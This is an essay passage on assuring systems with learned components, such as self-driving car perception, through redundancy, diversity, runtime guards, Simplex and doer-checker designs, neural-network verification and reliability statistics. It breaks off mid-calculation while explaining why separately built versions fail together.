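# Redundancy and diversity as grounds for partial confidence in systems with unverified machine learning

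## Why can a learned component not be verified or tested to the level that safety demands?

Redundancy and diversity are two long-established ways of building a reliable system from parts that may fail. Redundancy means having more than one component that can do a job, so that the system can still work if one fails. Diversity means making those components differ in design, data, sensors or method, so that they are less likely to fail together. Engineers now use both around learned components, whose behaviour comes from training on data and not from a written design. Examples include language models and the software that recognises pedestrians in a self-driving car. Since nobody can prove such a component correct, engineers add a second version, or a guard that checks the component's behaviour during operation and can override it, and argue that the combination deserves some confidence.

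*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024), a report by two specialists in safety-critical software, distinguishes modest confidence from dependability. Modest confidence is a justified but limited belief in some property, too weak on its own to establish that a critical system is safe. Dependability requires a justified expectation that the whole system will fail no more often than its critical requirements allow.

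### A detector without a full specification

The car's pedestrian detector, for example, receives a camera image as a grid of numbers and draws a box around each person it finds. Those boxes go into the local model, the system's current picture of its surroundings, and everything the car does next depends on that picture.

For an ordinary braking controller, engineers can write down a rule for correct behavior, such as "apply the brakes if the distance to the obstacle ahead is shorter than the stopping distance at the current speed". A reviewer can check the code against that rule. People understand the detector's requirement, "draw a box around every pedestrian", but a proof needs it defined in terms of pixel values, and nobody knows how to write that definition. It would have to include a child half hidden by a parked van and a wheelchair user at dusk, but exclude a life-size figure on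 a bus advertisement. A team that had such a definition could program it directly and would not need to train a detector.

Developers use labelled examples largely in place of a specification. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2021) describes how a team derives requirements for the model from those of the whole vehicle, collects data, and then experiments with data sets and training methods until the errors are few enough. Formal verification comes afterwards and covers only the properties that someone has encoded mathematically. The labelled examples give the right answer only for the images they include, and even those labels can be wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby note that training sets are so large that another AI system often does the labelling.

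A failure is a departure from behaviour that people specified or reasonably expected. An error is an incorrect value or configuration inside the system, which may or may not lead to a failure. A fault is the cause of an error, either a broken part or a design mistake. In March 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian walking a bicycle across a road in Arizona. In the last 5.6 seconds the car's software labelled her a vehicle, then "other", then a bicycle, then unknown, then a bicycle again, and never established where she was heading. Those labels were errors and the collision was the failure. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, the fault was at least partly a poor method of combining the sensors.

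A demand is an occasion on which a component must respond correctly, such as a pedestrian stepping into the road. The probability of failure on demand (pfd) is the chance that the component fails on a randomly chosen demand. A channel is one of several redundant paths from input to action in a system, and a coincident failure occurs when two or more channels fail on the same demand. Assurance is the work of justifying a claim that failures will stay below a stated bound. Engineers usually present the justification as an assurance case, a structured argument with claims and evidence.

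### What testing alone can show

If nobody can prove the detector correct, the obvious alternative is to drive the car for a long time and count. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, worked out how far this goes. They assume that failures arrive at a constant but unknown rate, take an observer who knows nothing about that rate beforehand, and ask what t₀ hours without a failure tell that observer. The probability of surviving a further t hours comes out as

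t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After n hours without failure, a system has an even chance of running another n hours without failure. The chance drops quickly for longer periods, so after a thousand hours without failure, the chance of a further billion is about one in a million.

Civil aviation regulators require that a failure that would bring down an aircraft not be expected to happen even once in the life of all aircraft of that type. A modern type makes 10⁸ to 10⁹ flights, so the limit is roughly 10⁻⁹ failures per hour. Supporting that figure by testing alone would take about 10⁹ hours, or some 115,000 years. Testing a thousand copies in parallel would still take more than a century.

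Cars may need a similar level of safety. American roads see a little over 10 fatal accidents per billion miles, which at 30 miles an hour is about 3 in every 10 million hours of driving. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that the public would accept self-driving cars that were only ten times better. They find a target of 100 or even 1,000 times better plausible, which would match or exceed the safety of airliners. This is a guess about public reaction, but the amount of testing needed depends heavily on it. With a target of only ten times better, even odds would take about a billion miles without a death. A large fleet could drive that far, but only after the cars were already on the road.

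The mileage must also come from demands sampled at random from the conditions of real use, and testers need a reliable way to tell a success from a failure. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) shows that the second requirement is hard to meet for a monitor that can order the car to brake. If the car brakes and no accident follows, analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened without the braking to judge whether it was necessary. Many logs also record that a failure occurred but not whether it was a missed hazard or a false alarm. An assessor who uses such logs can reach a dangerously optimistic conclusion even while trying to be conservative.

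Test evidence supports a reliability claim only for the version of the software that the testers ran, according to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021). A company that retrains its detector every month would have to collect that evidence again after each update. Newer statistical work relaxes this restriction where the assessor can argue that a change was an improvement, but for a retrained network that argument itself needs evidence.

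### How conventional software escapes the arithmetic

Airliners fly with certified software that nobody tested for 115,000 years. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) estimates that flight tests before certification might amount to a thousand flights. The even-odds result applies to an observer who knows nothing else about the system, but the assessors of conventional software know a good deal. They can trace code back to specifications and specifications back to requirements, and they can prove some parts correct. This evidence gives them confidence that the software contains no dangerous fault, though it does not measure a failure rate, and software without faults never fails, however long it runs.

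Write P for that confidence, as a probability, and q for the pfd the software would have if it did contain a fault. The chance of surviving n independent demands is then

P + (1 − P)(1 − q)ⁿ.

The second term shrinks as n grows, but the first does not depend on n. An assessor who can justify P = 0.99 can therefore claim at least a 99% chance of no failure over the life of the whole fleet before anyone has run a test.

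Testing deals with the remaining doubt. The assessor can use Bayes' rule to update on a run of demands without failure, but this requires a starting distribution for q, and nobody has a defensible one. *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions* (Strigini and Povyakalo, 2013) avoids this problem with conservative Bayesian inference (CBI), which starts from partial beliefs and fills in the rest as pessimistically as the mathematics allows. Here the assessor states only P, and q takes whatever value makes the prediction worst. That value lies between the extremes, because software that fails on nearly every demand would have been caught in the first test, and software that almost never fails would do no harm in the period that matters. Suppose that P is 0.9 and the software has passed 1,000 demands. The prediction for the next 10,000 is most pessimistic if the software has a fault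 that causes a failure about once in 4,000 demands, which is rare enough to escape the tests but common enough to appear later.

With a past demands and b future ones, the predicted chance of survival is

[P + (1 − P)(1 − q)ᵃ⁺ᵇ] / [P + (1 − P)(1 − q)ᵃ],

and at the worst q for each case it gives the following values, next to those for an observer who starts from ignorance.

| Belief before testing | Chance of no failure over an equal further period | Chance over a period ten times as long |
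|---|---|---|
| None (Littlewood and Strigini) | 50% | 9% |
| P = 0.5 | about 83% | about 60% |
| P = 0.9 | about 97% | about 93% |
| P = 0.95 | about 99% | about 96% |

The often quoted tenfold gain comes from the last column. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, if we have 95% confidence that there are no faults, n hours without failure make it likely that another 10n will also pass without failure. For this gain, Rushby and colleagues require a P above 0.9 and a number of failure-free demands that is at least about a tenth of the number in the prediction. Later use must also resemble the tests, and the software must not change.

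Under these conditions, Rushby and colleagues say the prediction is well above the lower bound set by P. But in the table, at P = 0.9, testing raises the assessor's confidence only from 90% to 93%, so nearly all of that confidence comes from examining the design.

Operators can extend the gain over time by bootstrapping. A new aircraft type initially needs assurance only for its first few aircraft in their first year, perhaps 10⁵ hours of operation, and 10⁴ hours of testing will support that. If that year passes without failures, it supports a claim about the second year, when the fleet is larger. The safety engineer Philip Koopman accepts bootstrapping where there is justified prior confidence, but objects when it rests on tests and experience alone. The earliest passengers still face more risk than later ones.

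Estimating P requires judgement even for conventional software. Strigini and Povyakalo suggest basing it on the record of earlier products from the same process, or on the share of faults that a verification method is known to catch, though they concede that nobody can be certain an earlier product had no faults. Rushby and colleagues offered the account as a hypothesis to test on certifiers. The long record of safe flying counts in its favour but does not give a value for P.

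A neural network is much harder to assess than conventional software because it has no chain from requirement to specification to code for an assessor to follow. It has only millions or billions of numerical weights, which training adjusted until the outputs looked right. Researchers have begun to link some clusters of artificial neurons to recognisable concepts, but Bloomfield and Rushby regard this work as still some way from the understanding that assurance needs. It is also implausible that the network is free of faults. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) drops that hypothesis for self-driving software because such software relies on imperfect machine learning for a complex task.

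An assessor can still use CBI with a weaker prior belief. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) gives the example of being 80% confident that the failure rate is below 10⁻³. The method then finds the most pessimistic distribution consistent with that belief. But confidence in 10⁻³ gives little support to a claim of 10⁻⁹. Without some prior probability that the system is perfect, the probability of long-run survival has no positive lower bound, and stricter claims again require more testing.

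### How much assurance, and in which part

Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that weak assurance supports failure rates of roughly 10⁻³, modest assurance 10⁻⁶ and strong assurance 10⁻⁹. They also mention an exceptional level of 10⁻¹² for AI systems that might threaten humanity as a whole. They call the allocation speculative, because the right figure depends on how many systems are in use and what harm each could do, but the numbers are still useful as orders of magnitude. Statistical testing can reach the 10⁻³ level with effort, but even that requires testers to reproduce the real environment faithfully and see no failures.

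Engineers can approach a learned component in two ways. From the dependability perspective, they trust it as little as possible, and in the pure form not at all. The safety argument relies on the parts around it, ideally conventional software simple enough to analyze fully. From the trustworthiness perspective, they try to make the learned component itself deserve trust, through careful training, fine-tuning, internal guardrails and automated examination, and then use the result to support the safety argument. Real systems fall between the two, depending on how much the safety argument relies on the learned component.

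In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) urge engineers to give up on making AI itself safe and to pursue its safe use instead. They call the alignment of opaque models an intractable problem, but their two-page position paper offers little argument for that claim. Their car example also shows a limit of their advice. A guard that protects pedestrians has to locate them, and usually only a learned component can do that, so the guard still depends on some trust in learned perception.

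### What verifiers can prove in 2026

The case that a learned component can be verified starts with mathematical proof. A neural-network verifier takes a network, a set of inputs and a set of forbidden outputs, and tries to prove that no input in the first set leads to an output in the second. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking systems, reports that this is the only method it covers that can determine whether any input in a declared set can change the component's output, and that it produces a certificate rather than a test score. A certificate covers every input in the set, including those nobody thought to test.

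Most leading tools propagate bounds. They start with the range each input may take and compute, layer by layer through to the output, a range that must contain each neuron's value. If the final range avoids the forbidden set, the property holds. If the ranges are too loose to decide, the tool splits the problem into cases and tries again on each. The general problem is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves all cases efficiently, so verifiers for large networks are usually sound but incomplete, as *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes. They should never certify a false property, but they may fail to prove a true one.

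An annual competition tracks progress in verifying neural networks. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports seven tools in the final ranking and 16 sets of problems in the main track. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports 13 tools and 24 sets. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in the rest. The largest network had 138 million parameters. These are strong results, but contributors pick the problems and filter them for difficulty, so the 94% success rate does not estimate how often a verifier would succeed on a new problem.

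The property proved matters more than the size of the network, and some proofs concern safety directly. One long-standing set covers 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has five inputs that describe the state of the aircraft, so engineers can specify in physical terms which advice would be wrong for which inputs. Another set concerns whether a network that certifies the safety of a controller is correct for every state within given limits, in systems with two to six state variables. In these cases a verifier does for a learned component roughly what program proof does for conventional code, and the dependability perspective in its pure form undervalues such work.

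For images, the properties are much narrower. Nearly all of them concern local robustness, which means that the network keeps the correct label for a given photograph under every small change to its pixels. One set of problems, on indoor robot vision, allows the camera to move by about a hundredth of a millimetre. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny pictures in ten classes, one network classified 83.5% of test images correctly, and the verifier could certify 66.0% against changes of at most 2 steps on the 255-step brightness scale. For changes of up to 8 steps, the figures for a comparable network were 57.2% and 35.5%. Assurance engineers start from a probability of failure on demand of 10⁻³, but in these tests at least a third of the images could not be certified.

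The closest thing to a pedestrian detector in the competition is a cut-down version of YOLO, a well-known object detector. Its proposers replaced the main part of the network with a much smaller one and fed it images of 52 by 52 pixels. The property holds if at least one box still identifies the same object after any permitted change to the image. According to *LipSSD* (2026), a paper on robust detectors, formal verification does not yet apply to large detection models and data sets. Even a full-size proof of this kind would start from a photograph in which someone had already marked the pedestrian, so it would not show how the detector performs on other streets. Bloomfield and Rushby make the same criticism of robustness research, because they want assurance that perception is accurate.

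Language models are even harder to verify. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ texts of ten tokens, and *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) notes that a verifier that cannot inspect the model's internals may have to query every one. Restricting the inputs to a set with a compact formal description avoids this, but ordinary conversation has no such description. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) used the model's internals to obtain certified bounds for GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, but only for the attention mechanism in its first two layers.

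The programs that verify neural networks can themselves be wrong. In the 2026 neural-network verification competition, one tool gave 94 answers that the organisers counted as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample, and the winning tool gave one such answer. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check. Ladner and colleagues describe neural-network verification as an open problem, as Kaulen and colleagues did the year before.

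The most ambitious proposal for verification is guaranteed safe AI, a programme that David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and others set out in 2024. It calls for a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which effects on that world are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable certificate that the AI system meets the specification within the model. Its proponents expect AI to do much of the work of writing the models and finding the proofs. Bloomfield and Rushby mention such proposals but say only that they are speculative.

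The proponents look right so far about the labour. The runner-up in the 2026 competition, Vibecheck, settled 3,108 problems, only 56 fewer than the winner, and its developers had the AI programming tool Claude Code write it in two months. The proponents' case is weaker for the model and the specification. Littlewood and Strigini observed in 1993 that a proof applies to a formal description of a product and its surroundings, and that any mismatch between the description and reality remains however good the proof is. The guarantee could cover only what the car does, since "do not drive into an occupied space" is easy to formalise, but the proof would then take the list of occupied spaces as given, and in a self-driving car that list comes from the detector.

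## Where can redundancy be placed around a learned component?

The software of a self-driving car has two main parts, perception and action. Perception builds the local model from sensor readings, and action uses that model to decide what to do. Action also needs a domain model, which describes how things in the world behave, such as how far a car travels before stopping on a wet road. Bloomfield and Rushby expect almost any system with learned components to have this structure, because interacting effectively with the world requires a model of it.

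Engineers can check action much more easily than perception. Suppose the car is about to move into the left lane. A guard can take the positions and speeds in the local model, calculate where each vehicle will be over the next few seconds, and block the move if any paths cross. The physics is well understood, so the guard can be conventional software that engineers verify with standard methods. But it takes the positions as given. If perception has missed a cyclist in the left lane, the guard will correctly calculate that the lane in the model is empty and allow the move.

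A guard could check perception in the same way only if it had an independent record of what is in the street, and usually there is none. A guard's value therefore depends heavily on where it gets its information about its surroundings.

### Guards with and without learned perception

Some guards can get the information they need without any learning. For example, an unmanned aircraft controlled by learned software might be safe as long as it stays inside a set block of airspace, known as a geofence. A conventional navigation system can locate the aircraft, and a conventional guidance system can take over if it crosses the boundary. Bloomfield and Rushby call such a system assuredly guarded, because guards with no learned parts can both check and enforce its critical properties. In an unassuredly guarded system, the guard relies on learning, typically for perception. A car that must avoid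 pedestrians usually falls into this second category.

Aviation already has a standard for assured monitors, ASTM F3269-17, which covers keeping an unmanned aircraft within safe bounds when it contains functions too complex to verify. According to Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020), the aim is for the US aviation regulator to accept such monitors as sufficient, so that developers can keep changing the complex function without recertifying the aircraft. That would spare them much of the work of gathering the evidence again after every retraining.

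The guard's response can be simple too. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, which stops aircraft from flying into the ground. When a crash is imminent, it performs one predefined manoeuvre, a roll followed by a pull-up.

Designers can sometimes change the task to make an assured guard possible. An autonomous shuttle bus on its own fenced track does not need to recognise cyclists. Many factory robots can work inside a "virtual cage" that conventional software enforces. These solutions give up some of the learned component's appeal, and they do not work for a car on public roads.

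### From no guard to several backups

Bloomfield and Rushby describe eight ways to arrange perception, action and guards. The simplest has no guard. Learned perception builds the local model, learned action software acts on it, and an error in either can reach the steering and brakes. A developer can claim only what the training and testing of the two components support, which does not amount to assurance from the dependability perspective.

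A backup guard is a conventionally engineered last resort that takes its input straight from sensors and can override the learned software's commands. It supports a strong claim, because engineers can assure the backup, and through it the system, without trusting anything learned. The claim fails for any hazard that the backup does not recognise. A geofenced aircraft may have only one hazard that matters, but a car faces many, and a US study sorted 5.9 million accidents into 37 categories. The obvious backup for a car is automatic emergency braking with a simple radar. When the American Automobile Association tested current braking systems, they helped to some extent with rear-end crashes but did nothing to prevent side-on crashes at junctions.

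There is still a case for the simple backup, because accidents begin in many ways but in the last second the only options are braking and swerving. The backup may therefore not need to identify the cause of the danger, but engineers would have to show that it always selects the right option.

Another option is a guard that checks actions using the same local model as the main software. Published examples include Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which aims to keep the car out of unsafe situations, and REDriver, which checks planned paths against Chinese traffic law. Such a guard catches bad decisions, and engineers can verify that it applies its rules correctly. They cannot claim that the car is safe, because neither the planner nor the guard can respond to a pedestrian who is missing from the model.

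Combining this action guard with an assured backup restores the strong claim. The action guard stops many bad manoeuvres early, so the backup has to intervene less often. Nuclear power stations use a similar arrangement. An operational control system runs the plant, a limitation system steps in to keep it within a safe envelope, and an assured shutdown system stops it if the envelope fails. The limitation system is valuable mainly because emergency shutdowns are disruptive and expensive. But in the car, one perception error can make both the planner and the action guard fail, leaving only the backup to keep the car safe.

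Giving the guard its own perception system and local model reduces this risk. The second model can be simpler than the first. To predict movement, the planner has to distinguish cars from pedestrians and even detect where a pedestrian is looking. The guard can treat everything as an unidentified object and draw a generous box around it. Yet Bloomfield and Rushby rate this arrangement no higher than a guard that shares the planner's model, because without some comparison between the two models nobody has grounds to trust either. Their rating seems harsh if it is about how the car would perform, since a pedestrian the planner misses may still appear in the guard's model. It is fairer if it is about what a developer can claim, because the benefit depends on how often both systems miss the same pedestrian, and nothing in the design measures that.

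Bloomfield and Rushby prefer to have the diverse perception systems build one model together, with an action guard that reads it. They consider the result weakly assured, which is better than unassured. This approach fails if the perception systems make the same mistake or if fusion, the method of combining them, introduces its own, as happened in the 2018 Uber crash. Cheng, Gulati and Yan (2019), in *Architecting Dependable Learning-enabled Autonomous Systems*, add that most fusion methods assume sensor errors follow a simple bell curve and give wrong results when they do not, and that fusion can be so rigid that one failed source stops the whole process.

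Bloomfield and Rushby suggest making sensor fusion safer by reversing the usual direction of perception, which in most systems runs from images to objects. Their approach follows predictive processing, a theory of how human perception works. The system uses its current model of its surroundings to predict the next sensor readings, compares the prediction with the actual readings, and adjusts the model to reduce the error. Small errors lead to routine updates, while a large error counts as a "surprise" and triggers slower, more deliberate reasoning. For example, if a vehicle that the car has tracked for some time suddenly disappears, the system might infer that an undetected white truck is hiding it, add the truck to the model and prepare to change lanes. The size of the error also provides a continuous check on the model's accuracy. Bloomfield and Rushby present this as a rational structure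 that justifies modest confidence, but they report no trial of it in a car.

An assured backup behind this fused model is the strongest arrangement with a single backup. Safety rests on the backup, and the diversity argument has to support only the claim that the backup will rarely be needed. Suppose the main software detects an object ahead, classifies it as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. At close range, the backup would detect an unclassified obstruction and brake hard. A safety layer with different perception could have detected the same obstruction earlier, also without classifying it, and changed lanes as a precaution. The arrangement still fails on a hazard that the learned layers and the backup all miss. It is also impractical, though not unsafe, if the backup has to intervene so often that nobody wants to ride in the car.

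### Narrow domains and matched backups

The last of the eight arrangements uses several backups, each for a different driving situation. A system's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which its developers allow it to operate, and a smaller domain contains fewer hazards. In *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025) describe how BMW built the safety argument for its Personal Pilot L3, which lets the driver look away from the road but works only in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. They note that changing the product's definition usually reduces risk more than any other measure. In one of their examples, a safe automatic lane change would need an unrealistically low failure rate from the planned sensors, so they drop the feature.

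A micro-ODD is a narrower domain, limited to situations that one simple guard can detect and handle. In *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) give the example of forward collisions on highways at less than 80 mph, where they think strong assurance of emergency braking is feasible. In dense traffic, a forward radar with hard braking might be the right backup. On an open highway, a longer-range camera that doesn't use AI, combined with gentler speed control, might work better. A backup matched to the situation should brake less harshly and raise fewer false alarms than one that must cover every situation.

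Something must then decide which situation the car is in, and a wrong choice could switch off the backup that the car needs. In their 2024 paper, Bloomfield and Rushby expect this selector to require machine learning, but think the task is simple enough that careful training and testing may provide adequate assurance. In their longer 2025 report, they think it conceivable that the selector could work without AI. If the selector needs machine learning, the last line of defence again includes a learned component, and the strong claim for the backups holds only as far as people trust that component.

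### Voting, switching and checking

The eight arrangements describe where guards go and what they read. Engineers also have to decide what happens when components disagree, and three families of designs handle this differently.

| | Voting | Simplex | Doer-checker-fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original purpose | Surviving broken hardware | Upgrading control software safely | Detecting a faulty computer with a second one |
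| Normal control | The majority of channels | A complex controller | The doer |
| Response to a problem | Outvote the odd channel | Switch to a simple controller while it can still recover | Block the doer's output and use the fallback |
| What defeats it | Most channels make the same mistake | The system cannot measure its own state, or the switch itself fails | The checker misses the hazard, or the fallback fails |

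Voting originally meant running copies of the same software on several computers and taking the majority output. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi pointed out in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (1995) that this does not protect against design errors, because every copy contains the same error. Redundant channels around a learned component must therefore differ to be useful. In the BMW design that Werling and colleagues describe, one channel uses cameras, one radar and one lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The car makes an emergency stop if at least two of the three channels signal for one.

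The two-out-of-three rule balances missed obstacles against false alarms. Suppose that each channel misses 1% of obstacles and gives a false alarm in 1% of clear situations, and that the errors are independent, which is a large assumption. If any one channel could trigger the brakes, the car would miss one obstacle in a million but brake needlessly in about 3% of clear situations. If all three had to agree, it would miss about 3% of obstacles and brake needlessly in one clear situation in a million. With two out of three, both rates are about 0.03%. Werling and colleagues need both to be low because they treat needless hard braking as a safety matter with its own requirement.

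Sha and his co-workers at Carnegie Mellon University designed Simplex to solve a problem with upgrading computers that vote on their output. If engineers upgrade only a minority of the computers, the majority outvotes the improvement, but if they upgrade the majority and the new version has a bug, the system fails. Simplex instead pairs an untrusted complex controller with a trusted simple one. The two can produce different outputs as long as both meet the safety requirements, much as an oxygen mask can replace an aircraft's pressurised cabin. To demonstrate Simplex, the team had a computer balance an upright pendulum and invited the audience to insert bugs of their choice into the control software. The pendulum never performed worse than under the simple controller.

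A decision module chooses between the controllers. It must switch while the simple controller can still save the situation, and *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common way to set the rule. Engineers first work out the recoverable states, those from which the simple controller can always keep the system safe. They then shrink this set by the furthest the system could move before the next check. For a car that approaches a stationary obstacle at speed v and can brake at rate b, the recoverable states are those where the distance d is at least v²/2b. If the complex controller might accelerate at rate a for the time Δt until the next check, it can stay in charge only while

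d ≥ vΔt + ½aΔt² + (v + aΔt)²/2b.

At 20 metres per second (72 km/h), the car needs 25 metres to stop if it brakes at 8 m/s². If the module checks ten times a second and the car can accelerate at 3 m/s², the module has to switch at just under 28 metres.

The rule works whatever the complex controller does, so it suits a neural network as well as buggy code, but it needs the value of d. Sha and colleagues assume that the system can observe its own state, which is reasonable for a pendulum with a sensor on its pivot, but in a car d comes from perception. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), which applies the design to deep learning, adds that engineers have to devise a new switching rule for each use. The guarantee also requires the simple controller and the decision module to run in every control cycle. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that an operating-system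 fault that crashes either one removes the protection.

Sha generalised the idea in the 2001 paper *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Foo's slides on the paper summarise its argument that diversity matters less than a simple, reliable core that can keep the critical functions going. Splitting a development budget among diverse versions can even reduce reliability, depending on the architecture. This favours the backup guard over a second learned channel wherever a simple backup is sufficient.

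Doer-checker designs developed from pairs of computers in which one commands and the other monitors. Mehmed, Steiner and Čaušević describe a version for cars in *Formal Verification of an Approach for Systematic False Positive Mitigation*. The doer plans a path, and the checker uses its own perception to map the free space around the car. The checker passes the path to the steering and brakes only if the path lies entirely within that space. But a car at speed still needs commands when the checker rejects a path. Steiner notes in *Safety Architectures for Self-Driving Cars* that the car must be fail-operational, meaning that it keeps working after a failure. The computer scientist Hermann Kopetz therefore proposed four subsystems, which TrustMotion's *E/E Architectures on the Way to Level 4* lists as a primary driver, a monitor, a fallback and a decision system that chooses between them.

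The protection redundancy gives depends on how separate the redundant parts are. *SafeDSE* (2026) lists which faults each arrangement handles. A checker on the same processor as the component it checks (the doer) can catch an implausible output. A checker on a different processor can also keep working when the doer's hardware fails. Only a checker with a different implementation avoids repeating a design fault in the doer.

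Real products mix these designs. BMW's car normally follows a comfort channel, which fuses data from all the sensors to plan a smooth ride. Each type of sensor also supplies its own safety constraints, and if the car violates the constraints from two or more types, it switches to a safe fallback path. This is a sensible way to limit the harm from bad fusion, because the safety check doesn't rely on the fused data.

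### What guards cost

A guard that intervenes when nothing is wrong can cause a crash, for example by braking suddenly on a clear road so that the car behind runs into the vehicle. Mehmed and colleagues trace many false alarms to ordinary differences between the doer's and the checker's local models, which occur even when neither component has failed. The checker's perception is simpler and draws larger boxes around objects, so a path that safely passes a parked car in the doer's model may clip the box in the checker's.

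Mehmed and colleagues' remedy is to send the checker's map of free space to the doer, which then plans only in space that both maps show as free. They used an automated proof method to show that this removes the false alarms, provided that at most one part of the system fails at a time. The proof does not cover missed hazards. A faulty map from the checker cannot lead a working doer into danger, because combining the maps can only remove free space. The ride is less comfortable, since the car must stay out of the larger boxes.

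Abrupt interventions are harder to avoid. *The Safety Shell* (2023) compared several designs in simulated driving. Every design with error detection detected when the main channel proposed a dangerous path, but some could respond only with a fallback planner that stopped the car. A design based on RSS failed to reach its destination in two tests with a pedestrian walking in the lane. The paper's proposed design switches among several channels that can each continue the journey. It kept the car moving more often without reducing safety, but each extra channel is another driving system to build and maintain.

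Engineers can also make the fallback response less abrupt. In *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2024), the vehicle continues its last planned manoeuvre if that is safe, otherwise follows a prepared fail-safe path, and makes an emergency stop only if neither is safe. *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2019) blends the commands of the complex and simple controllers instead of switching between them at once. However, the average of two safe commands can be dangerous. If one controller steers left around an obstacle and the other steers right, the average command steers straight into it.

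*Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) sets out a different approach, in which the main controller must give the monitor an argument that its proposed action is safe, and the monitor checks the argument before the car acts. *"Certified Control" Safety Architecture for Autonomous Vehicles* (Richmond, 2020) contrasts this with conventional monitors, which have to interpret sensor data themselves. The hope is that a small monitor can then avoid both missed dangers and needless interventions, since checking an argument is often easier than finding one.

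More layers also make the system harder to design. The main software has to be designed around the backup, because a safe manoeuvre may still trigger the emergency brakes, in which case the planner must choose a worse one. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that engineers have to design all the layers together to avoid needless interventions, while keeping them different enough for the diversity argument to hold. These two aims conflict. Redundancy also doesn't always make the individual channels easier to develop. Werling and colleagues wanted to relax the development requirements for each of BMW's channels, but the car industry's safety standard allows this only if each channel can meet the safety requirement alone, and none of them can.

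The layers also affect each other, which makes it unreliable to estimate safety by measuring how often the learned driver gets into danger and the monitor's coverage (the share of those dangers that it averts), then combining the two. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, tested this in a driving simulator. They trained a neural network to drive, saved it at five stages of training, and ran each version through 2,400 scenarios with and without a monitor. The monitor used lidar and conventional software to detect obstacles and apply the brakes.

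At the easiest traffic level, the second version of the driver would have crashed 0.50 times per kilometre without the monitor, and the fifth 0.29 times. But the monitor's coverage fell from 76% to 57%, because the better driver had learned to avoid the situations that the monitor handled well, and the monitor could not handle a larger share of the dangers that remained. With the monitor on, the fifth version crashed slightly more often than the second, 0.125 times per kilometre against 0.12. With twice as many other vehicles, the fifth version had 26% fewer crashes than the second without the monitor, but 18% more with it.

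The monitor reduced crashes for every version of the driver. All the versions were very immature, so the figures are weak evidence of how common the effect is on real roads. The simulation also left out accidents that false alarms might cause. The monitor gave false alarms in about 0.4% to 1% of safe time steps, which at ten steps a second is one every 10 to 25 seconds, though many probably belonged to the same event. Still, the experiment shows that a monitor's coverage can change when the driver changes. A developer who retrains the learned component therefore has to test it again together with its monitor, even if the monitor has not changed.

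## Why do separately built versions fail on the same inputs?

The case for a second channel often starts with multiplying failure probabilities. Suppose that each of two channels fails on one demand in 10,000 and that either one alone can keep the system safe. The system then fails only when both do, and 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ gives 10⁻⁸. Reaching that figure by multiplication would avoid much of the testing needed to show it for the whole system. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) calculate in *Modelling software design diversity* that an assessor needs about 46,000 demands without a failure to be 99% confident in a probability of failure on demand of 10⁻⁴. Engineers completed a test of that size on the protection software of the Sizewell B nuclear reactor. By the same formula, 10⁻⁸ would take about 460 million demands.

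The multiplication is valid only if the channels fail independently, meaning that knowing one has failed does not change the chance that the other fails. The error rates given earlier for two-out-of-three braking rest on the same assumption.

Software engineers first examined whether separately built versions fail independently in their work on N-version programming. In this method, several teams write the same program from one specification without talking to each other, and the system runs all the versions and uses the majority output. Both theory and experiment show that the teams' mistakes are related even though the teams never communicate.

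### Demands that are hard for everyone

The theory comes from *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985), which treats the development of a version as a random draw from all the programs that teams might write for a given specification. Each demand x then has a difficulty θ(x), the chance that a program drawn this way fails on x.

The pfd of an average program is the mean of θ over all demands, written E[θ]. Now take two programs that different teams developed separately. On any particular demand x, the two draws have nothing to do with each other, so both programs fail with probability θ(x)². Averaging over demands gives the chance that both fail on a random demand:

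E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The first term on the right is the result of the simple multiplication. The second is the variance of the difficulty, which is never negative and is zero only if every demand is equally hard. Some demands are almost always harder than others, so pairs of versions will, on average, fail together more often than the multiplication predicts, even if the teams worked in perfect isolation.

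The difference can be large. Suppose that 99% of demands are easy, with θ = 0.0001, and 1% are hard, with θ = 0.1. An average program fails with probability

0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.1 ≈ 0.0011,

or about one demand in 900. Independence would put the joint failure probability at 0.0011², which is about 1.2 × 10⁻⁶. The correct figure is

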